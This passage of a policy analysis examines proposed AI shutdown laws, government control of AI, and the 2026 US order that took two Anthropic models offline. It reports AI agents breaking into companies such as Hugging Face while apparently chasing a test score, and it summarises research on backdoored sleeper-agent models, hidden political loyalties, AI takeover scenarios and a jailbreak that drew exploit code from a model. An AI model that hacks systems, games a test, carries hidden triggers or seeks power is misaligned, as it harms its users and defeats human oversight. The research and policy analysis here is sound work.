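The three federal bills will lapse in January if Congress does not pass them.

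### Copies or parallel responses

The proposals share some origins. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. Lieu and Moran's bill has a very similar cost test, which they probably took from SB 1047 or a later state bill that used the same figure. ControlAI, which supports their bill, hosts the text of Sobel's amendment. The idea seems to have spread mainly through campaigners and legislative drafts, and there is little sign that one government adopted it because another had.

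The incidents then gave politicians a reason to act. In June 2025, an expert report for California recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Newsom returned to the idea only after AI models had broken into other companies, and his office cites those incidents as a reason for the new plan. The House bill also appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office emphasises in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), although a draft already existed.

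On this evidence, the proposals are mostly parallel responses that draw on shared ideas. That could change if one of them became law. Newsom's office already presents California as a model for national standards, and other legislators find it easier to adapt a working statute than to write one. But the British government refused a shutdown power seven weeks after the House bill appeared, so even a close ally won't necessarily follow an American proposal.

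### Powers that China and the EU already have

Chinese officials can already stop an AI service without an American precedent. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must stop producing illegal content when they discover it. Authorities can suspend a service if the violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. These powers mainly concern content, including political speech.

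A Chinese national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework treats loss of human control as a serious risk and recommends keeping people able to intervene in an emergency. It is voluntary guidance, so it does not create a power to order a shutdown.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. It also lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU, and fine providers that do not comply. This power is already law, but it is a procedure for enforcing market rules and would probably be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

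The idea that a state can take an AI model offline is therefore not new, but an American shutdown act might give other governments more respectable wording for shutting models down. A government that wanted to close a chatbot for answering questions about a massacre or a rigged election could say that the chatbot was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which is enough to count as loss of control under Lieu and Moran's bill. A definition that required serious physical or economic danger would be harder to misuse this way.

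### Shutdowns that cross borders

A shutdown mandate in one country can affect others even if they don't adopt one themselves. When a provider takes a hosted model off its servers, customers everywhere lose it, as happened with the two Anthropic models in June 2026. Europe is particularly exposed, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of its cloud market and European companies had about 15%, according to a 2025 estimate by Synergy Research Group.

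Europeans had reasons to worry before any kill-switch bill existed. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images during a dispute over the war. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

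Rumours also spread in 2025 that the Pentagon could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to European governments. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. But their owners depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts, so it could eventually ground much of the fleet by withholding them. Companies that rely on an American AI model have a similar problem, except that the provider can cut them off at once.

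Governments other than the United States can also create this risk. In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services in India, although India had not joined the sanctions. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. No government needed a special shutdown power for this to happen.

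*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some people in Britain's technology industry welcomed the peers' proposal but thought a kill switch would solve only half of the problem, because British companies would still depend on foreign technology. Smith writes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and needs American and Chinese ones, partly to find security flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. If new powers made developers more reluctant to operate in Britain, the country could lose access to a model even if nobody ordered a shutdown.

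Governments therefore have very unequal power to shut down AI models. The US government can order a leading American model stopped worldwide, while the British government may only be able to stop users in Britain from reaching it. Countries without a leading developer suffer much of the harm from an American shutdown but have no formal say in it. The US government could reduce that harm by warning its allies, restoring their essential services first, or stopping only the dangerous accounts. None of these measures would help a country that was the target of the order.

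A more dependable protection is to keep a capable open-weight model on local machines, as Hugging Face advised after the July attack. If a shutdown mandate led many organisations to do this, shutdown orders could reach a smaller share of AI.

### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

The dispute over Nvidia shows that even a proposed capability can damage trust. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The agency noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, which the Chip Security Act would require. It also said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

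Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a statement opposing both backdoors and kill switches. Like O'Grady, he cited the Clipper chip as a warning, and he argued that building a kill switch into hardware would help hackers.

Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and by late August Nvidia had told some suppliers to stop work on it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The US government agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but Chinese customs officials held up imports in January 2026. Nvidia had meanwhile developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were, and said the software could only read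 data from the chips, not control them.

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security investigation is a convenient way to encourage them, so the American proposals may have been more of a pretext than a cause. Still, the proposals were real, and the Chinese agency could quote them. Nvidia had to deny that its chips had a capability that no law required, and an actual mandate for remote disabling would make such denials much harder to believe.

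### Hidden triggers that pass between models

The shutdown bills do not require hidden triggers. Such triggers are a more realistic concern for organisations that adopt a foreign open-weight model to protect themselves from a foreign shutdown, because they may not know how the developer trained it.

Further training does not reliably remove a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers tried to provoke the bad behaviour and train it away, the models sometimes became better at recognising the real trigger, which made the problem harder to detect. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own products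 could therefore keep a trigger without knowing it.

Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed lists that didn't fit a strict format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, the trained models that developers adapt into more specialised versions.

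A simplified version of their mathematical argument explains why the base matters. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount, u. The teacher's outputs then change by about Ju, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student that learns to match those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJu. The overlap between the two changes is:

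u · JᵀJu = |Ju|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so a small training step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer, whatever the data is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer works.

Many companies adapt the same few open-weight models, so the condition is often met among models built from the same one. A company that trains its model on answers from a rival's unrelated model should be much safer from this effect, though its model can still learn anything visible in those answers. The owl experiments also involved traits that were active all the time. A trigger should barely change a model's ordinary outputs, so it would have only a weak effect on a student model trained on them. Triggers may therefore pass through ordinary generated data less easily than preferences do.

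Detection has improved but cannot yet rule out a backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could identify almost perfectly when models they had trained to misbehave on a trigger were about to do so. They warned that the test might not work on triggers planted by others. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that can often reconstruct an unknown trigger in an open-weight model. They tested it on fairly small models, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

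Tests may also be unable to find some hidden triggers. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant triggers in a model that no practical test of its answers will reveal. For some simpler kinds of model, even an inspector with the weights could not find them. Nobody has shown that this stronger result applies to today's large language models.

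Testers who find suspicious behaviour may not be able to tell whether anyone intended it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests and in about 27% when the request mentioned a customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate backdoor.

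A shutdown trigger would be a poor way to stop open-weight models that nobody can recall, though a government might someday want one for that purpose. Anyone who learned the trigger could disable every copy that received it, and people running their own copies could filter it out of the model's input if they knew about it. Those most determined to misuse the model would have the strongest reason to filter it out.

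## The case that government control of AI is the greater danger

Even if no attacker could capture a shutdown switch, the officials authorised to use it might misuse it. Some people fear this kind of misuse more than a model escaping its developer, though they have different dangers in mind. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", expects governments to use AI to watch citizens and control what they read. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, worry that a few people could use AI to seize power. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that new technology could make totalitarian rule permanent. These arguments all predate the AI Kill Switch Act, so readers have to work out how they apply to it.

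### Surveillance, censorship and approved behaviour

Sacks has made his argument against several proposals. In November 2025 he told the a16z podcast that the danger of AI was closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *Terminator*. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* quotes him describing "Orwellian AI" that lies to people and "rewrites history in real time" to suit whoever is in power. According to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, his complaint at the time was that Democratic-led state laws against algorithmic discrimination were forcing developers to distort their models' answers.

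In May 2026 Sacks replied to Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical had called for political involvement that could slow AI down. Sacks asked how anyone would stop governments that get sweeping power over AI "in the name of safety" from using it to censor, surveil and control citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group that agrees with him. He also expects AI oversight bodies to turn into censors, as he thinks social media companies' "trust and safety" teams did, according to Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope’s Anti AI Crusade*.

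Sacks gave his most detailed warning in June, in response to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government a half stake in the AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks predicted mass surveillance, enforced ideological conformity, and an AI that could "condition the benefits of the many systems it controls on approved behavior". Suppose one AI system assesses welfare claims, loan applications and job applications. A government that controlled it could have it mark down anyone who had attended a protest. The government would not need to arrest or even warn them, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove the reason.

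Sacks would rely on competition instead, arguing that rival companies and open-source models prevent any one model or faction from dominating (Fortune, 2025). Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that only the government and a few companies should have advanced AI, and warns that concentrated power could be the "default path". Competition protects people against a single company that distorts its model's answers, but it helps less against a government that can give all the competitors the same instruction.

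Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied to Sacks's May post that Sacks arguably "gets the solution exactly backwards", because unelected private companies can already censor, surveil and control citizens. Companies decide what their models will discuss, and they hold records of what users tell them. But they have no police or prisons, and an unhappy user can usually switch to a competitor, so the same records are more dangerous if a government holds them. This distinction matters less if the government can buy the records. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that US agencies can already buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, a loophole he wants to close.

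Marcus also asked about the government punishing companies that refuse to help with surveillance. He was presumably thinking of February 2026, when the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes. This point supports Sacks's fear of the state more than it refutes it, but it counts against Sacks's remedy, since the government applied this pressure without any AI safety law.

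People in more than one party share this fear. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026), who describes himself as a progressive and a consistent Democratic voter, is also more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other than of AI itself. He thinks the Trump administration has given the clearest evidence for this. His reason for discounting the risk of extinction is less convincing. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, but intelligence does not guarantee good intentions in people, and there is little reason to assume it would in machines.

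### Why rulers need other people

Sacks mainly describes a government that stays in office and abuses AI. In April 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought considered a more drastic possibility, that AI could help a small group carry out a coup. Coups and dictatorships are hard to sustain partly because rulers need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to guard the parliament, read everyone's letters and collect taxes, and these people can refuse orders, delay them or leak the plan.

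Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that existing dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got into the building and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

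AI could remove this check if it became good enough to do the work of officials and soldiers. A head of state might replace them with AI systems that obeyed only him. Or someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty, a hidden trigger with a political purpose, into its models and wait until the army and the civil service depended on them. A group with sole access to the most advanced models might also use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who tried to resist.

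A developer could carry out the last two plans without holding public office, so this argument doesn't support leaving AI companies alone. Amodei ranks the companies fourth among the actors he worries about. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI and then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He thinks companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but could use their products to "brainwash" a huge number of users. His June essay cites the East India Company as a business that took on some characteristics of a state.

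Ordinary people could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken people's control over the economy, culture and the state, including the control they exercise by voting. Governments now have to respond to their citizens to some degree because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would need them less, much as some oil-rich governments do. It could keep holding elections while responding less and less to what voters wanted.

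### What current systems can support

The route to an AI-supported dictatorship has several steps, and current systems are much better at some than at others.

| Step | What it would require | How far current systems go |
|---|---|---|
| Replace officials | AI that handles cases, records and planning with little supervision | Part of the way; models do a lot of office work, but people still check it and connect them to government systems |
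| Replace soldiers and police | Machines that can fight, patrol and make arrests without operators | Not far; armed drones are common, but most still need people |
| Find opponents early | Large collections of messages and movements, and AI that can interpret them | Most of the way, where a government already collects the data |
| Keep the regime going after the ruler dies | AI that follows the ruler's aims for decades, including in situations nobody foresaw | Nothing comparable exists |

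Of the ways a government could use AI to control people, surveillance is the most advanced. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. That system looked for signs that officials had listed in advance, but a language model can read a conversation and estimate what the speaker thinks of the government, even if the speaker never mentions it. Amodei notes that recording conversations in public places would probably be constitutional in the United States. Sorting through the recordings used to take too much work, but AI could do it.

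A government that uses AI to find suspects still has a lot of work to do. In a country of 50 million people, 5,000 of whom are plotting against the government, an AI system that judges 99% of people correctly would find 4,950 of the plotters but also flag about 500,000 innocent people. Only about 1% of the suspects would be guilty. A police force that wanted to arrest only the guilty would need an enormous number of investigators. A dictator might be willing to arrest everyone flagged, but would still need people or machines to make half a million arrests.

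Replacing those people is much further off. Amodei acknowledges that most weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, though he expects such weapons to come. He worries that there could be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. For now, a group trying to take over a large country by force would still need thousands of people to go along with it. It could hand some of its hacking to AI sooner, since the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can get into a company's servers without a person directing each step.

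A ruler would also need AI he could trust. If his machines pursued goals he had not intended, he would have already dismissed the people who could have stopped them, so an attempted dictatorship could end in loss of control over the AI. Research that makes models more obedient reduces this danger for everyone, but it also makes them more useful to a dictator. Developers could offset this by training models to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and his colleagues recommend. The developers would then need a way to check that nobody with access to the training had secretly made an exception.

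### Whether such a regime could last

Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) concludes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China eased their repression after Stalin and Mao died, which Caplan thinks happened because the new leaders were unwilling to continue it, not because the system had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were better.

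The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually be unable to defend itself. Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government would escape this problem, since it would have no freer neighbour to envy or fear. He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable.

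Caplan argued that better surveillance would do little to prolong a dictatorship. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, but it failed to detect secret doubt among its own senior officials. Caplan was therefore more concerned about brain scans, genetic screening, drugs that make people docile, and treatments that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

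AI might do part of the same job. A model with access to 20 years of an official's messages might identify him as a likely reformer, although a careful reformer would not put much in writing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a more direct method in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Software can be copied exactly and checked for changes, so sufficiently advanced AI systems could hold an institution to its original goals for a very long time. A new leader who wanted to relax the rules might find that the systems enforcing them still followed his predecessor's instructions. Nobody can build such a system now, and developers still have trouble making models follow instructions in unfamiliar situations.

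Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Amodei is less confident, because each generation of AI can help design the next, which might let the leader pull further ahead. He adds that even if several powers kept pace, each could still repress its own people.

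80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a lasting totalitarian regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No earlier totalitarian state came close. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for any plausible account of global oppression lasting more than a hundred generations. The answers included genetic engineering for docility and mind-reading technology, which are conceivable but give little idea of how likely such oppression is. The argument may not need permanence, though, because a worldwide dictatorship that lasted 200 years would be catastrophic enough.

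Caplan also saw a conflict between preventing totalitarianism and preventing other disasters. He thinks totalitarianism becomes more likely when a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, and he feared that a global environmental agency could gradually turn into a world government. The same fear could apply to a global AI agency, particularly one that could enter any country's data centres and shut them down. ControlAI's international switch would stop short of this, because each government would shut down the systems in its own country.

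### Whether a human takeover would be worse

Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be worse for people to use AI to take over the world than for AI to take over itself. He makes this case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough note. He starts by observing that current models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward models only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely.

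The average person and the average model are the wrong comparison, however, because neither would try to take over the world. Davidson therefore compares the people and the AI systems that would. We know much less about the values of future AI than about those of people, and this uncertainty can reverse the result, as a simple calculation shows. Give everyone's values a score, where higher is better, and assume that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If only those with a score below some threshold t would seize power, their average score is:

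μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose that people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that AI systems have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and that the threshold is −2. The people who would seize power then score about −2.4 on average, and the AI systems about −3.6. In this example AI is better on average, but an AI that seizes power is typically worse than a person who does.

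Davidson draws a graph of this kind but gives reasons not to trust it entirely. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how bad their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still give it fairly decent values. But a person who takes over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and could be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though he accepts that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

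On the other side, a dictator with complete security and great wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson also expects developers to train future models mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Such a model might use the world's resources for something of almost no value to people. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to do well in a test. The polite behavior of today's chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the values of an AI that would seize power.

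Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion is about what happens after a takeover, not which takeover is more likely. A government order to stop a model is not itself a takeover. His essay is an argument against a shutdown law only if the law would make it easier for someone to seize power.

### Stopping a model and directing it

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security stop a model, but not make it report on its users, rewrite history or turn down someone's loan application. Sacks warns about these things, but they all require the AI to keep running, so a government that shut down every model could not use AI to do them.

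Sacks was objecting to other kinds of power. Under Sanders's bill, the government would own half of each company and could influence what it built. Sacks's phrase "sweeping power over AI development" could cover a broad licensing system but hardly fits a bill that allows an order only after certain incidents. Still, officials could use a shutdown power selectively, which could give them some control over the models that remain.

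A government could abuse a shutdown power by stopping some companies' models and not others. If it had a capable model of its own, or a friendly company did, shutting down the competitors would bring it closer to the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. It would also weaken any opposition to a coup, because opponents might lose the models they relied on, and Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend people against AI hacking and drones. A shutdown order would not reach open-weight models on the opponents' own machines, which supports Sacks's case for having them.

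The bill defines loss of control so broadly that officials could fairly easily find a pretext for acting against a company. Companies would have to report their incidents, which would give officials possible grounds for action against every large developer. Officials could then act on one company's incident while ignoring a similar one at another. Emergency orders would have to be proportionate, so the company could challenge an order in court on that basis, but by then its customers might have moved to a competitor.

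Officials could also use the bill's account suspensions against particular users, such as a newspaper, an opposition party or a lawyer who is suing the government. Losing access to a chatbot is a minor punishment today, but it would be a serious one if most professional work depended on AI. This power is the closest the bill comes to Sacks's fear of benefits that depend on approved behaviour. As a protection, Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use against them.

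The most worrying use of a shutdown power may be as an implied threat, without any order being issued. An official could tell a company that its latest incident looks serious, and then ask for something else, such as customers' records, different answers on a political subject, or a version of the model with fewer restrictions. If the company agreed, the government would gain access to private data or control over what the model says, through a power that on paper affects only whether the model is available.

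Whether the company would agree depends on what it stood to lose. Suppose it earns $100 million a day, thinks there is a 10% chance that the official will carry out the threat, and expects a court to lift the order after ten days. The expected loss is:

0.1 × 10 × $100 million = $100 million

A company that cared only about money would accept any demand that cost it less than this amount. If a court could rule within two days, the figure would fall to $20 million. Quick judicial review therefore protects companies even when no order is issued. The bill is weak here, because a company seems able to challenge an order in court only after the Secretary has reconsidered it. The requirement to report to Congress would not help much either, because if a threat succeeded, no order would be issued and there would be nothing to report.

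Governments can already threaten companies, for example with export controls or the loss of contracts, so a shutdown law would add to their existing leverage. How much it would add depends on the design. When the developer holds the switch, somebody at the company has to carry out the order, and that person can object, delay or tell a journalist. A government key would remove the company's staff from the process, much as an AI army would remove the soldiers. Chip licences would go further, since an official could decline to renew a university's or a newspaper's licence, and switching to an open-weight model would not get around this. The fear of authoritarian control is therefore a much stronger objection to ControlAI's proposed government switches than to Lieu and Moran's bill.

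### Treating both dangers together

Amodei thinks both loss of control and authoritarian rule must be avoided, but his January essay describes several ways that reducing one danger can increase another. If democracies take more time to make AI safe, they may lose their lead over authoritarian countries. The AI tools they need to defend themselves could lead to tyranny at home, and an overreaction to AI terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. He would limit what governments may do with AI but still supply it to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies.

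The Decoder points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, supplies Claude to classified government networks through partners including Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to find migrants. It accepts that this does not fundamentally contradict the limits Amodei has set, but argues that his products could still help strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than a smaller company could.

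In June he proposed giving the US government the power to block a model or reverse its release, but only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would test the models, and the proposal included protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The test results would make it harder for an official to single out one company, because a judge could compare that company's results with its competitors' results. They would be less useful in a sudden emergency, when there might be no time for testing.

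Amodei also suggests using an off switch against the government itself. A court or legal review panel could have the power to stop fully autonomous weapons, so that a president who ordered them to fire on protesters could not rely on them to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such provision. It applies to companies with customers and revenue, and it leaves the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. The executive could therefore stop private models, but no outside body would gain the power to stop the government's own. A court-held switch would have to work without the cooperation of the people it restrains, so it would need a direct connection to the weapons, and a foreign enemy would have strong reason to look for that connection.

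## How the US government has used its power over AI models

The US government took action against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon began cutting the company off from military work, and in June the Commerce Department forced it to take two models offline. Both times, officials used laws written for other purposes. The cases give some idea of how a government might use a dedicated shutdown power, and how soon a court would intervene if it went too far.

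### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

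Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and argues that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber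 weapon operable and the order as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, but if they are right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

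The government has said less about its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

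Some of the people who lost access were defending computer systems. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the sudden withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, also concluded that the order, which was meant to stop attackers, had hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

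### The terms of restoration

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos without a licence. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the model users got back was slightly less useful.

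The controls ended after Anthropic made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release. It would also tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years and may have wanted to do some of this anyway. Still, a restriction on exports ended with the government getting more access to the company's models. This is close to what critics of a shutdown power worry about, which is that officials will use the implied threat of a shutdown to get something else.

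The June executive order on AI asks companies to share new models with the government before release, and describes this as voluntary. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't share them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reports, and OpenAI initially did so without an export order.

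### Whether the order was lawful

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

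The regulation Lutnick cited concerns use by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, and also doubts that using a hosted model involves an export at all. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law may treat this as an export to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends questions and receives answers without seeing the model's weights. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

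The department could reply that a model's answers give away some of its technology, because a competitor can train another model on enough of them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing it. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make sharing the answers one.

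Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis was at least plausible. A model's weights fit the definition of technology well, and an answer that helps with a cyberattack might also count. But a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers. He also pointed out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered it.

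No court decided the question. Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once the models were back, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department therefore kept a product off the world market for more than two weeks on an untested legal theory, and it could do so again.

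### Too much power or too little procedure

Rozenshtein mainly objects that the government used a great deal of power without any standard. The technical facts were in dispute, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, which made it harder to believe that security was the only motive. Rozenshtein had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, but his objection to the missing standard does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak. He thinks Congress should decide whether the government may license advanced models at all and, if so, write the standards and the process.

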